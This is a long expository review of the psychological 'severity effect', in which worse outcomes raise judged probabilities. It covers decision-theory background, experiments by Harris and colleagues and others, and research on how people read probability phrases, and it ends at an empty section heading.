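# The severity effect: how bad outcomes raise judged probabilities

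## What the severity effect is and what must be kept apart

People sometimes give an event a higher probability because it would do more harm. Take a three-foot rise in sea level around a small island. In one version of the case the island is low, several thousand people live on it, and the rise would drown it. In the other version the island stands on high cliffs and the same rise would leave it untouched. Someone who has read the same projections in both versions has the same grounds for estimating how likely the rise is. If that person nonetheless answers 15% for the low island and 10% for the high one, the extra five points are a severity effect: a higher probability given to an event because its consequences are worse, with the evidence about its likelihood unchanged. (Psychologists have used an island of this kind in experiments on phrases such as "unlikely".)

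The event here is the rise of the water, not the flooding of the low island. The size of the island's population doesn't help predict how high the sea will rise, but it would help predict whether the island will flood, because the people who live there may build a wall. Raising an estimate after learning something relevant is not a severity effect, however bad the outcome.

Decision analysts would place the effect among what Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, call motivational biases, in which the desirability or undesirability of an outcome influences a judgment. Wishful thinking is also a motivational bias, but it works in the opposite direction. Montibeller and von Winterfeldt regard all motivational biases as hard to correct, whereas some purely cognitive errors disappear once someone points out the logic. Harris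 (2009), in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability*, observes that people care most about accuracy in decisions with the most extreme outcomes, so a bias that grows with the stakes would do the most harm in those decisions.

### Probability, utility and expected loss

A judged probability, also called a credence, is how likely a person believes an event to be, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Utility is how good or bad an outcome would be for whoever has to decide, and severity is the bad end of that scale: how bad the outcome would be if it happened. To compare two courses of action, a decision-maker multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. The sum is the expected utility of the action. Where only one bad outcome is in question, the calculation shrinks to

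expected loss = probability × loss.

Harris illustrates it with a man deciding whether to take an umbrella when the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. Getting wet has a utility of −100 for him, carrying the umbrella −10 in any weather, and staying dry without it 0. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 0 = −30, so he should take it. With these utilities, he should take it whenever the chance of rain is above 10%. If he is wearing a suit that rain would ruin, so that getting wet has a utility of −1,000, he should take it at any chance above 1%. The suit lowers the probability at which he should take the umbrella, but doesn't change the chance of rain.

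The same arithmetic explains why an unlikely disaster can deserve more money than a likely nuisance. Suppose a town faces a 1% chance this year of a flood costing $100 million and a 20% chance of a storm costing $1 million. The expected loss is $1 million from the flood and $200,000 from the storm. If the town cares only about expected cost, it can reasonably spend up to five times as much on removing the danger of the flood, even though the flood is twenty times less likely. The costs don't change either probability, so an observer who saw the two budgets would be wrong to conclude that the town thought the flood more likely.

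Standard decision theory separates how likely an event is from how good or bad its outcome would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes the best-known version, which Leonard Savage published in 1954. In Savage's theory, an agent has beliefs about states of the world, which they are uncertain about and cannot control, and desires about outcomes, which are the good or bad things that happen to them. His axiom P4 requires that the size of a prize not affect which of two events a person thinks more likely. Someone who would rather bet on heads than on tails for a $10 prize should also prefer heads for a $10,000 prize. Savage needed this axiom to infer people's beliefs from their choices, which he could not do if the prize itself could change how likely heads seemed.

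The assumption of independence also matters for a practical reason. Harris cites a 1962 remark by the psychologist Ward Edwards that the mathematics of expected utility could survive without some such assumption, but that it is very hard to see how anyone could then apply it to a real decision. Suppose an engineer estimates how often a dam will fail and an economist estimates what the failure would cost. A third person can multiply the two figures only if the engineer's estimate does not already partly reflect the cost.

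Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, argues that people often do not judge how likely an outcome is separately from how bad or good it is. Theorists had assumed that they do, partly because anything else looked irrational: "a slight chance ought to be a slight chance", whether of a cold in February or of a research grant. Weber's review of the evidence instead supports an explanation based on asymmetric loss, where underestimating a quantity does more harm than overestimating it by the same amount, or the reverse. A patient who underestimates a slight chance of cancer may skip check-ups that would have saved her life, while one who overestimates it goes through some unnecessary monitoring. On this view, a raised estimate is a sensible response to the consequences of being wrong. That may well be true for the patient, who acts on her own estimate, but it is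 less reassuring for anyone else who has to use it.

### Counting severity twice

The trouble starts when a probability that already contains an allowance for severity goes into a formula that multiplies by severity again.

Suppose the council of the low island has $15 million to spend. The evidence supports a 5% chance of the three-foot rise within the council's planning period, and the rise would destroy $200 million worth of homes and land, so the expected loss is $10 million. A sea wall that removed the danger entirely would cost $15 million, more than the expected loss it would prevent. The same $15 million would repair an old dam that has a 30% chance of failing and would do $60 million of damage if it failed. That is an expected loss of $18 million, so the council should repair the dam.

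Now suppose that the adviser who supplies the probabilities is so appalled by the thought of the island flooding that he puts the chance of the rise at 10%. The wall then appears to save $20 million, which makes it look worth its price and better than the dam, so the council builds it. The islanders have paid $15 million for protection worth $10 million and have done nothing about the larger expected loss. The calculation counted the severity of the flood twice, first in the $200 million, where it belonged, and again in the additional five percentage points.

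A defender of the adviser might say that losing a homeland is worse than any sum for property can express. If so, the council should put the loss at $400 million and keep the probability at 5%. This also gives $20 million, so the council still builds the wall, but others can see how it got there. A councillor who thinks $400 million is too much can object to that figure, and the 5% can still be used for other decisions, such as the height of a new harbour on the island with cliffs. If the adviser instead raises the probability to reflect the concern, a second official who shares it and puts the loss at $400 million will count it twice and get $40 million without noticing the mistake.

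Government agencies have done something similar as a matter of policy. Nichols and Zeckhauser (1986), in *The Perils of Prudence*, examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated the risk of cancer from chemicals. Its assessors aimed at a "plausible upper bound" and leaned towards the higher figure at successive steps. They often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. For the estimate of maximum individual risk, they assumed that a person spent their whole life at the point of greatest pollution, never leaving even to go to work. They also counted benign tumours in laboratory animals together with malignant ones. The excesses multiply, even though each choice looks prudent on its own. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles the expected value of each, the result is 2⁵ = 32 times the expected risk.

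Officials who had to decide on regulation usually saw only the upper bound. An official who then set a strict limit because cancer is a terrible disease was adding caution to an already cautious estimate. Nichols and Zeckhauser propose separating risk assessment, which is largely scientific and estimates the danger, from risk management, which decides what to do about it. They also point out that the exaggeration varies between agencies and between hazards, which distorts the ranking of dangers in a way that uniform exaggeration would not. Money therefore goes to the dangers that assessors have exaggerated most, and the public may end up less safe than with realistic figures. A quarter of a century later, the Mercatus Center (2012) still complained that federal regulators were blurring the line between assessment and management.

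An outsider can find the written rules that made the EPA exaggerate and undo their effect, but a severity effect in one person's estimate leaves no such record.

### Four things that severity can raise

A worse outcome can raise the probability a person believes, the probability she states, her rating of the risk, or her demand for precaution. Any one of these can change while the others stay the same. For example, a resident of the low island who reads the projections as supporting a 10% chance of the rise could demand more precaution without believing that the rise is more likely.

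Dwelling on the fate of her home may lead the resident to believe that the chance is 15% rather than 10%. She would then plan on 15%, and would still say 15% if asked in private with nothing at stake. Or she may still believe 10% but tell the council 15%, because she fears that it would do nothing if she gave a low figure. In that case only her stated probability, the number or phrase she gives when asked, has risen. If severity changes the belief itself, the explanation is called belief distortion. If it changes only the answer, the explanation is called response bias. A single reply of "15%" fits both. The council is misled by five percentage points either way, but only a resident who knows she inflated her answer can correct it by going back to what she believes.

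She may also believe and say 10% but rate the risk at nine out of ten, while her counterpart on the cliffs rates it at two. Neither of them is necessarily mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common meanings of the word. In one, a risk is simply the probability of an unwanted event, as in "the risk is about 50%". In another, risk is probability multiplied by severity. This sense became influential with an American study of reactor safety in 1975 and is now the standard technical one in many disciplines. Anyone who uses it ought to rate the low island's risk higher. Researchers use "perceived risk" to mean a rating of how risky something is, which can mix likelihood with harm. The entry adds that even the phrase "risk perception" is misleading, since these ratings express attitudes and expectations. If people in a survey rate deadlier hazards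 as riskier, that alone is not evidence that they think those hazards are more probable.

She may also demand a sea wall without changing what she believes or says. The same entry gives the example of an aeroplane engine that may have a serious defect. Delaying the flight is right even if the engine is probably sound, because flying with a faulty one is so much worse than leaving late. Justifying a precaution can take much less evidence than justifying a belief in the danger.

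Fear can produce the same demand with less justification. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, argue that when a prospect is frightening enough, people neglect its probability and exaggerate the benefit of preventive measures. A frightened islander might pay as much for the wall at 1% as at 10% without having raised her estimate, because she is ignoring the probability. How much a person will pay for protection is thus a poor guide to how likely she thinks the harm is. Harris makes the same criticism of much of the early research, from the 1950s and 1960s, which inferred beliefs from choices. Since a choice depends on both probability and utility, a strong aversion to losses could explain many of the results without any change in belief.

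### Why comparing different events misleads

Terrible events usually have a lower base rate than mild ones, meaning that they happen less often. This makes it hard to detect a severity effect by asking people to judge how likely both kinds of event are and comparing the answers, because the comparison is also between rare events and common ones.

Suppose a drug causes stomach upset in 10 patients out of 100 and liver failure in 1 out of 100, and a doctor estimates the two rates at 11% and 3%. These estimates don't show whether severity affected the doctor's judgment. The estimate is lower for liver failure, but liver failure is in fact rarer, so severity could still have raised the estimate. The liver failure estimate is also three times the true rate, while the one for stomach upset is nearly right, but this difference need not be an effect of severity. People tend to overestimate low frequencies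 in general, and the doctor might also have said 3% for a harmless side effect that occurred in 1 patient out of 100, such as a change in the colour of the urine.

Weber reports an experiment with Denis Hilton in which people put a number on a doctor's phrase "slight chance". Most gave a higher number to a slight chance of gastric disturbances than to a slight chance of skin cancer, because stomach trouble is much more common. Among those who considered the two equally common in their own case, skin cancer got the higher number. The difference in base rates had hidden an opposite effect of severity.

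The opposite confusion has occurred in medical diagnosis. Harris discusses data in which radiographers overrated the probability that a lesion was a malignant tumour rather than a benign cyst or a normal variation. Malignant tumours are relatively rare as well as severe, and the general tendency to overestimate rare things would produce these overestimates even if severity had no effect. Harris applies the same reasoning to weather forecasters, who have overestimated the probability of severe weather. People also judge accidents and fires to be more common than they are after reading about so many of them in the news. This error comes from a skewed sample of cases, and it could arise even in someone whose estimates were unaffected by how harmful the outcomes were.

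A sound test therefore has to keep the event and the evidence the same and change only the harm, as in the example of the two islands. Real events seldom allow this, because their true probabilities are hard to establish and people know different things about them, so two people can reasonably give different estimates. For these reasons, Harris used fictitious scenarios and gave every participant the same objective basis for an estimate, so that any systematic difference between the groups could be attributed to severity.

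## Testing whether severity alone changes a numerical estimate

A sound test must give everyone the same evidence, and that evidence must determine a correct answer without making it obvious. If people could count or calculate the number, severity would have little effect on their estimates. If the evidence were too vague, they would fill the gaps with whatever they knew about real accidents and diseases. The stories that accompany the evidence should differ only in the consequence, and each person should read only one. Anyone who read both would notice that the evidence was the same and would probably give the same number twice.

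The experimenter then has to compare the two groups with each other as well as with the correct answer, because people misjudge proportions for many reasons unrelated to harm. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, mention that black squares may catch the eye more than white ones. They also point out that errors near either end of the scale tend towards the middle. Someone judging a true chance of 5% can guess up to 95 points too high but only 5 points too low, so a group of unbiased but inexact people will average more than 5%. These errors affect both groups, and subtracting one group's average from the other's removes them. Comparing the averages with the correct answer shows whether severity moved people towards the truth or away from it.

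### Why earlier experiments did not settle the matter

The choice experiments of the 1950s and 1960s do not meet this standard, since a choice reflects utility as well as belief. In many of them, participants guessed whether they would draw a marked card from a pack, and they said yes more often when a marked card brought something good. Harris cites later work by Windschitl and colleagues that explains this without any change in belief. A person who must answer yes or no may choose the hopeful answer while knowing that it is hopeful.

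Pruitt and Hoge (1965) had participants watch 24 flashes, each from one of two lights, and rate the probability that an unseen 25th flash would come from Light A. Across conditions, the payoff for a flash from Light A ranged from a gain of 50 cents to a loss of 50 cents. Participants rated the flash as more probable when it was worth more, so they gave losses lower probabilities than gains, which is the reverse of a severity effect. Harris objects that people who volunteer for an experiment don't expect to leave it owing money. If participants assumed that the experimenter had arranged for gains to come up more often than losses, the payoff was evidence about the next flash, and the conditions differed in that evidence as well as in their consequences.

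Irwin (1953) compared guesses about outcomes that won a point with guesses about outcomes that lost one. A difference between the two does not show whether the prospect of winning raised the guesses or the prospect of losing lowered them. An experimenter needs to compare each with a neutral outcome to find out.

Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) came much closer to a sound design, but they studied good outcomes. They compared desirable outcomes with neutral ones and kept the evidence in view while people made their estimates. In about 1,300 judgments, people rated the good outcome as more probable only 30% of the time, which is why the paper's title calls the wishful thinking effect "elusive". Bar-Hillel and Budescu suspected that much apparent wishful thinking outside the laboratory comes from people judging one-sided evidence fairly. A football fan who mostly reads about his own team's strengths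 could overrate its chances just because of what he reads. Harris later ran four studies of good outcomes with displays like those described below and found no effect either. These studies don't show what happens with bad outcomes, and Harris knew of no direct test of those when he began.

### The orchard experiments

Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) ran such a test in *Estimating the probability of negative events*. In their first study, participants looked at a grid of 2,236 coloured cells representing the apple trees in an orchard. Grey trees bore good apples and yellow trees, scattered randomly among them, bore bad ones. Half the participants read that a pesticide had made the yellow trees' apples fatally poisonous, and that the farmer's young daughter often picked apples in the orchard despite his warnings. The other half read only that the yellow trees' apples were sour. Everyone then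 estimated the chance that the daughter would pick a bad apple if she picked one at random from any of the trees.

The correct answer was therefore the share of yellow cells, whichever story a person had read. Participants spent about two and a half minutes on the whole study, far too little time for most people to count the cells. Each participant judged three grids: one less than 5% yellow, one 50% yellow and one more than 90% yellow. They answered on a scale from 0% to 100% in steps of five.

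The group that read about poison gave higher estimates at all three levels. Harris writes that he was surprised to find an effect in such a bare and obviously fictional setting, so the second study repeated the first with the same materials and new people. The third study used blue and black cells instead of grey and yellow, and bad trees made up about 20%, 50% and 80% of the trees. Severity raised estimates in both studies.

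Harris gives the size of the effect as partial eta squared, which here is the share of the differences between people's average estimates that severity accounts for. It was .09, .04 and .02 in the three studies. These figures are hard to relate to a decision, but the published test statistics also determine the gap between the two groups in percentage points:

gap = √[F × MSE × (n₁ + n₂) / (3 × n₁ × n₂)]

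F is the test statistic for severity, MSE is the variance that severity does not explain, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and 3 is the number of estimates each person gave. For the first study, this gives √[7.36 × 174.60 × 73 / (3 × 40 × 33)], or 4.9 points. In the table, p is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if severity had no effect. Psychologists conventionally call a result significant when p is below .05.

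| Orchard study | People after exclusions | Partial eta squared | Gap in percentage points (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | .09 | 4.9 (1.3 to 8.4) | .008 |
| 2 | 100 | .04 | 2.6 (just above 0 to 5.2) | .046 |
| 3 | 227 | .02 | 3.2 (0.1 to 6.3) | .043 |

Weighting the studies by precision gives an average of about 3.3 points. The gap in points grew slightly from the second study to the third, but partial eta squared halved because people's answers varied more in the third.

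In the first two studies, when the true chance was below 5%, the sour-apple group estimated it at 13% on average. That error of at least eight points has nothing to do with severity, and it is larger than the gap between the groups. Comparing only the poison group with the true value would have wrongly attributed that group's whole error to severity. When the true chance was 50%, the sour-apple group was nearly right and the poison group's estimate was too high. This counts against the idea that thinking of a poisoned child merely made people look more carefully at the grid.

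The stories in the first two studies were not well matched. The poison version had a pesticide, a daughter who ignored warnings and a worried father, all missing from the sour version. People were told to suppose that the daughter picked an apple at random, so her habits should have made no difference, but someone reading quickly might have answered a vaguer question about how likely she was to come to harm. For the third study, Harris put a contaminated pesticide and a concerned father into both versions. That makes it the best evidence of the three that severity alone raised the estimates, even though its p-value is only just below .05.

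Harris also excluded many people before the analysis: those who were under 18 or claimed to be 90 or over, repeat entries from the same internet address, anyone who took 15 minutes or more, and anyone who put the three grids in the wrong order. The rules are sensible and he applied them in every study, but in the first study they removed 17 of the 50 people who had read about sour apples and 10 of the 50 who had read about poison. Two of the rules depend on what people did after reading their story, so if the duller story led to more careless answers, the remaining groups were no longer comparable. The imbalance may well be chance, but it affects the study with the largest gap. In the third study, the statistics for the main test correspond to 208 people, although 227 remained after exclusions.

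### The bomber studies

Harris next used a story about a British bomber that is running out of fuel and whose pilot has to release its bomb over the landscape below. The picture showed a grey rectangle with a blue river running across it and a circle in the middle. The bomb could land anywhere in the circle, but it would not explode in the river. For one group, the grey area was a densely populated city, and a bomb that hit it would kill all the inhabitants. For the other, it was uninhabited fields. Harris varied the width of the river to produce a low, medium or high probability of hitting land.

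Here severity made no detectable difference. Of the 100 participants, 61 remained after the exclusions, and the averages of the two groups differed by 0.7 points. Harris suspected that the picture explained this result. An orchard consists of separate trees, so people can think of the chance as a number of trees out of the total, whereas the bomber picture showed continuous areas. In a fifth study he therefore laid a grid over the landscape and said that the bomb could land in any of the squares within the circle. This time 110 of the 165 participants remained after the exclusions, and the difference was 1.2 points, again not significant.

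These results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that worse outcomes seem more likely. The destruction of a city is worse than the death of one child, so the rule predicts a larger gap in the bomber story than in the orchard story. But both studies were too small to rule out an effect as large as the one in the orchard story. If severity raised estimates by three points in the bomber story, a study as precise as the first would detect it about one time in five and one as precise as the second about two times in five, so the two would both miss it nearly half the time.

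According to a footnote in the thesis, the 2009 article includes the three orchard studies and two later ones that varied whether anyone could still do something about the outcome, but not the two bomber studies. The thesis therefore contains five tests of severity alone, while the article includes only the three that were positive. Adding the bomber studies lowers the weighted average gap from 3.3 points to roughly 2.5.

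Leaving out the two failures also makes the effect look more dependable. Even if the true gap in the orchard were 3.3 points, three studies of this precision would all reach significance only about one time in six. The three successes therefore took some luck, and the two failures are less surprising than they look. The researcher behind Replication Index, a blog on the credibility of psychological findings, explains that effects look larger and more robust than they are when non-significant results are missing from the published record.

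The article's abstract limits its claim to "a controllable event", so Harris and colleagues were not presenting the effect as universal. But the article doesn't show the order in which the ideas arose. In the thesis, the idea that control matters comes after two null results and after a first explanation, the format of the picture, had failed. An explanation found this way can still be correct, but it needs stronger support from new data than one predicted from the start.

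### Dice, chemicals and real money

The 2017 paper has three more tests of severity. Its main subject is whether people think they are safer than other people, so in each experiment the outcome affected the participant in some versions and someone else in the rest.

In the first of these tests, Study 3 in the paper, Harris and colleagues recruited 389 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person estimated two probabilities. One was the chance of rolling at least two sixes in four throws of a die, which is 1 − (5/6)⁴ − 4 × (1/6) × (5/6)³, or 13.2%. In the severe version, two sixes meant losing a $100 note found in the street to a rich and arrogant stranger, while in the neutral version nothing depended on the throws. The other was the chance that the contents of a container dropped from the air would reach underground watercourses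 shown on a map. Depending on the version, the contents would either poison a city's water supply and kill thousands or make the water taste very slightly different.

People gave higher estimates for the severe outcomes, by roughly five points averaged over the two stories. The evidence for this effect (F = 9.87, p of about .002) is stronger than any from the orchard, and a Bayesian analysis favoured a model that included severity over one without it by 13 to 1. The effect did not differ significantly between the stories, which is reassuring because the two versions of the dice story differed in much besides the loss, including the unpleasant stranger. As in the orchard, severity did not explain most of the error. The average estimate of the dice probability across all participants was 23%, ten points too high.

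All the tests so far used imaginary harm. In Study 4, an experimenter approached 200 people on the University College London campus with a bag of six counters, one of them red. A player would draw four times, putting the counter back after each draw. In the severe condition, a player who drew the red counter at least once would lose £5 that the experimenter had provided, while the neutral condition involved no money. People estimated the chance of drawing the red counter at 45.7% when money was at stake and 37.2% when it was not. The gap of 8.5 points (p = .015) is the largest in any of these experiments, though its 95% interval runs from about 2 to 15 points.

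The correct answer was 1 − (5/6)⁴, or 51.8%, so both groups guessed too low and the group facing a loss was closer to the truth. A severity effect can reduce an error as well as add to one, so subtracting a few points from an estimate to correct for severity will sometimes make it less accurate.

The £5 may not have felt like the participants' own money. Many winners went to hand it back and were surprised that they could keep it. In Study 5 the researchers therefore hid the note in an envelope with a signed form stating that it now belonged to the participant. They recruited 240 people and kept the 189 who correctly answered every question about who was playing and who stood to lose. This time severity had no overall effect. In the loss condition, people whose own money was at risk gave significantly higher estimates than people judging another player. Study 4 had shown a difference in the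 same direction, but no significant effect of whose money it was. When the researchers analysed the two experiments together, they found no significant difference between them and attributed the discrepancy to sampling noise. They did not calculate a pooled figure for severity. The evidence from real losses consists of one positive result and one null result, both with a stake of only £5.

### Replications and very small probabilities

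Harris and his collaborators ran all of the orchard, bomber, dice, container and counter experiments. The 2017 paper also cites Bilgin (2012) and Risen and Gilovich (2007), in which people overestimated the likelihood of negative events relative to neutral ones, so other groups have reported the general finding too. But independent repetitions of the orchard experiment are hard to find, as are meta-analyses of severity and numerical estimates from 2018 onwards.

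Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, made the related argument that people mistake the excitement of having something at stake for a sign that the outcome is likely, which would make both good and bad outcomes seem more probable than neutral ones. De Molière and Harris (2016), in *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, could not reproduce the earlier results, and their Bayesian meta-analysis favoured no effect. The 2017 paper describes this as a failure to replicate the findings for good outcomes. The failed replication therefore weakens the idea that any high stake raises judged probabilities, but it leaves open whether severe harm does.

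Studies of real dangers can't replace a controlled replication. In two online studies, Rigoli asked each person to judge how probable events such as an economic crisis or a rise in violent crime were, how bad they would be and whether society could intervene. Since people know different things about such events, a correlation between their ratings of probability and badness would not isolate the effect of severity.

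The experiments also can't show how severity affects estimates of 1% or 0.1%, the range that matters most for catastrophes. Only the first two orchard studies included a true value below 5%, and their response scale moved in steps of five percentage points. A participant who thought the chance was 2% had to choose between 5% and 0%, which the scale labelled "Absolutely Impossible". The lowest level in the third study was about 20%, and the dice probability was 13.2%.

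The effect at such low probabilities depends on whether severity adds a fixed number of points or a fixed proportion. If it adds three points to every estimate, 50% becomes 53%, which raises the expected loss by 6%, while 2% becomes 5%, which makes the expected loss two and a half times as large. If it instead raises every estimate by 6% of its own value, 2% becomes 2.12%, and hardly any decision would change. In the orchard studies, the gap did not differ significantly between the low, medium and high grids, which fits a fixed number of points better than a fixed proportion. However, the third study came close to a significant difference (p of about .06), and the samples were too small to distinguish reliably between the two forms.

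A gap of about three points is also small compared with the differences between people. In the orchard studies, among people who had read the same story and seen the same grids, each person's average estimate varied with a standard deviation of about 7 to 12 points. A severity effect this small can be seen in the averages of large groups, but if one person's estimate is three points too high, the person could just as easily be bad at judging proportions.

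## Interpreting and choosing probability words for severe outcomes

People judging a real danger often have only a phrase to go on, such as a doctor's statement that a side effect is "unlikely" or a forecaster's that a flood is "very likely". Psychologists call such a phrase a verbal probability expression. Severity has more room to affect how people judge these phrases than it had with the grid of apple trees, because the share of yellow trees was a fact, whereas a phrase covers a range of numbers. Weber cites research in which people took "likely" to mean anything from 50% to 99%, with most answers around 80%. A reader could therefore take "likely" to mean 85% for a deadly flood and 75% for a harmless one, and both readings would fit the word's ordinary meaning.

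A speaker chooses a phrase to express a belief or a number, and a listener guesses the number from the phrase. Suppose a forecaster thinks a hurricane has a 10% chance of striking but calls it "likely" so that people will take notice. Severity has raised her stated probability. Listeners who know her habits may still understand her to mean 10%, while others will prepare for something near 80%. If she had instead said "unlikely" and a frightened listener had taken that to mean 30%, severity would have affected only the listener. Because severity could affect either person, and in different directions, researchers have to test speakers and listeners separately.

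### Why the early results disagreed

Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, studied how listeners interpret these words. In their experiment on a doctor's "slight chance", people who considered skin cancer and stomach trouble equally common gave a higher number for skin cancer. Weber and Hilton suggested that a severe event draws attention to the higher probabilities a phrase could mean, and called this a "worry effect". They also found strong effects of context that neither severity nor base rate could explain.

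The numbers people assign to probability words may not keep rising as outcomes get worse. Patt and Schrag (2003) report in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability* that when Weber and Hilton told people that conditions such as warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer were equally common, the numbers rose with severity at first but fell for life-threatening conditions. Weber's own summary doesn't include this fall. Both accounts can be right if people gave cancer a higher number than a mild complaint but a lower one than a moderately severe complaint. Still, the discrepancy matters for extending the worry effect to catastrophes.

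Fischer and Jungermann (1996), in *Rarely occurring headaches and rarely occurring blindness*, asked whether "rarely" means the same for both. Harris and Corner (2011), in *Communicating environmental risks*, count the paper among those that found no effect of severity, but Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006), in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, cite it as a demonstration of one.

Patt and Schrag found the reverse of a severity effect in listeners. They gave 152 science students at Boston University one of four questionnaires, all set in Boston in early September. Two described a powerful hurricane near Bermuda that might strike the city with winds over 100 miles an hour, although such storms usually hit the Carolinas or head out to sea. The other two described a cold front that might bring snow flurries. Students in the listener's role read that the event was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely" and chose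 one of seven probability ranges. The most common choice was 1–10% for the hurricane and 10–33% for the snow. Students in the speaker's role read that the chance was 10% and chose one of seven phrases. "Unlikely" was the most common choice for both events, but more students chose "medium likelihood" or something stronger for the hurricane than for the snow.

Patt and Schrag found the symmetry reassuring because they thought that forecasters exaggerate the chance of a disaster and audiences correct for it, ending up with roughly the right probability. They worried about the practice of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Its 2001 report gave seven phrases fixed meanings, from less than 1% to more than 99%, whatever the event. If authors keep to this scale and don't exaggerate, readers who still correct for exaggeration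 will underestimate the chance of the worst outcomes. For example, a 10% chance of $10 million in hurricane damage is an expected loss of $1 million. Readers who take the chance to be 5% will calculate half that loss and buy too little insurance.

However, the experiment doesn't show that the exaggeration and the correction cancel out. The listeners all read the same phrase, "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". None had to interpret "medium likelihood", which some speakers had chosen for the hurricane, so Patt and Schrag couldn't tell whether an audience would have taken it to mean 10%.

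### How base rates could produce both results

Hurricanes are also rarer in Boston than snow, and this difference could have produced the results for listeners and speakers even if severity had no effect.

Listeners use what they know about an event to interpret a phrase about it. They take "likely" to mean a higher number for rain in London than for rain in Cairo. Wallsten, Fillenbaum and Cox found this dependence in professional weather forecasters, who judged medical examples, and in students, as they describe in *Base rate effects on the interpretations of probability and frequency expressions*. Weber describes the result as a weighted average:

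reading = w × usual meaning of the phrase + (1 − w) × base rate

Suppose a reader usually takes "unlikely" to mean 20%. She gives that meaning a weight of 0.7 and her own estimate of how often such an event happens a weight of 0.3. She thinks that a cold front like this one brings snow 30% of the time and that a hurricane like this one reaches Boston 2% of the time. She will then read "unlikely" as 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23% for the snow and 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 2 = 14.6% for the hurricane. If the thought of a devastated city added three points, the hurricane would reach 17.6%, still below the snow. Comparing the two events would then suggest that severity lowers judged probability, even though it raised her estimate for the hurricane.

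Base rates have the opposite effect on speakers. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 40% chance, which people may call "likely" if the event usually happens 20% of the time and "unlikely" if it usually happens 60% of the time. By that standard, a 10% chance of a hurricane in Boston is high, so a student could choose a stronger phrase for it without wanting to alarm anyone. When severe events are also rarer, base rates can therefore hide a severity effect in listeners and produce what looks like one in speakers, which is the pattern that Patt and Schrag found.

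This explanation is plausible, but Patt and Schrag's data cannot confirm it. Their questionnaires presented both events as unusual and did not measure how common the students thought each one was. Wallsten and his colleagues also found that base rates had less effect on interpretations of low words, which include "unlikely", than on those of neutral words such as "possible" and high words such as "usually".

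### One island, with and without cliffs

Harris and Corner removed the difference in base rates by using the same event, a rise in sea level around an island, in both versions of their story. The island had protective cliffs in only one version. The story called the rise "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely", the phrase Patt and Schrag had used, and readers said what probability the phrase conveyed.

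Participants gave higher probabilities when the island would disappear, whereas Patt and Schrag had found lower ones for the hurricane with the same phrase. The most obvious difference between the experiments is that the rise in sea level is equally common in both versions of the island story. This is the best reason to think that base rates caused much of the earlier conflict.

Harris and Corner ran three studies, with 101, 83 and 191 participants. In one of them, the reader also acted as a speaker by passing the estimate on to a friend. People who pass on an estimate have another reason to raise it, because the listener may not realise how serious the outcome would be. This is a form of the asymmetric loss explanation.

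The samples were modest, and the studies are not independent confirmation, since Harris had also led the orchard experiments. But they extend the finding from coloured cells to words, and their design avoids the main flaw of the earlier research on phrases.

### When the listener suspects tact

Bonnefon and Villejoubert attribute the higher readings to tact rather than worry. Speakers often use words that normally express doubt to soften remarks that threaten a person's "face", the public self-esteem that people try to protect in themselves and each other. Someone who tells a colleague that he is "possibly" mistaken may be quite sure of it. A patient who hears that he will "possibly" go deaf may likewise think the doctor is fairly certain and is breaking the news gently. He has less reason to suspect tact if the doctor says he will "possibly" have trouble sleeping.

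To test this, Bonnefon and Villejoubert analysed the answers of 810 adults in France. Each person imagined their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and also that they would "possibly" suffer from deafness. Both conditions had an incidence of roughly 4% in France, so base rates should not have led people to interpret the word differently. People rated how well each probability from 10% to 100%, in steps of ten, matched what the doctor thought, and the researchers took the best-matching value as that person's interpretation of the word. At the end, people said whether the doctor had used the word because he was unsure or to be tactful.

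| Condition | Readers who thought the doctor unsure | Readers who thought the doctor tactful | All readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insomnia | 57% (669 people) | 71% (141 people) | 59% |
| Deafness | 55% (324 people) | 74% (486 people) | 67% |

People who attributed the same motive to the doctor gave nearly the same probability for both conditions. For example, the 295 people who thought the doctor was unsure about both gave 56% for deafness and 57% for insomnia. The overall gap of eight points arose because 60% of people thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, while only 17% thought so about insomnia. For deafness, the average estimate was 74% among people who thought the doctor was being tactful and 55% among the rest. If only 17% had thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, and these two averages had stayed the same, the overall average for deafness would have been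 about 0.17 × 74 + 0.83 × 55 = 58%, and the gap would have disappeared.

The order of the questions weakens this evidence. Participants gave their probabilities first and explained the doctor's motive afterwards, so someone who had given deafness a high probability could have chosen tact to justify it. Assigning the motive would be more convincing, for example by telling half the participants that this doctor never softens bad news. Bonnefon and Villejoubert also excluded the 131 people who thought insomnia was worse news than deafness. That is reasonable in a test of severity, but the results then describe only people who ranked the conditions as the researchers expected.

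If the explanation is correct, the patient judges deafness more probable because he infers that the doctor thinks it more likely than "possibly" suggests, not because deafness is terrible. He will be right whenever the doctor really is being tactful. Liefgreen and colleagues cite studies of two-person conversations in which speakers did soften bad news this way, choosing weaker phrases for more severe events.

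Politeness is a weaker explanation when the forecast is official. A panel of climate scientists writes for governments and the public, has no personal relationship with the reader to protect, and may have fixed the meaning of its phrases in advance. Liefgreen and colleagues expect politeness to matter less in official warnings for this reason, citing Harris and Corner for the same view. Tact can therefore explain higher readings in a doctor's surgery, but not why people seem to read "unlikely" as a higher probability when the sea threatens to cover an island.

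### Weather forecasters and the risk matrix

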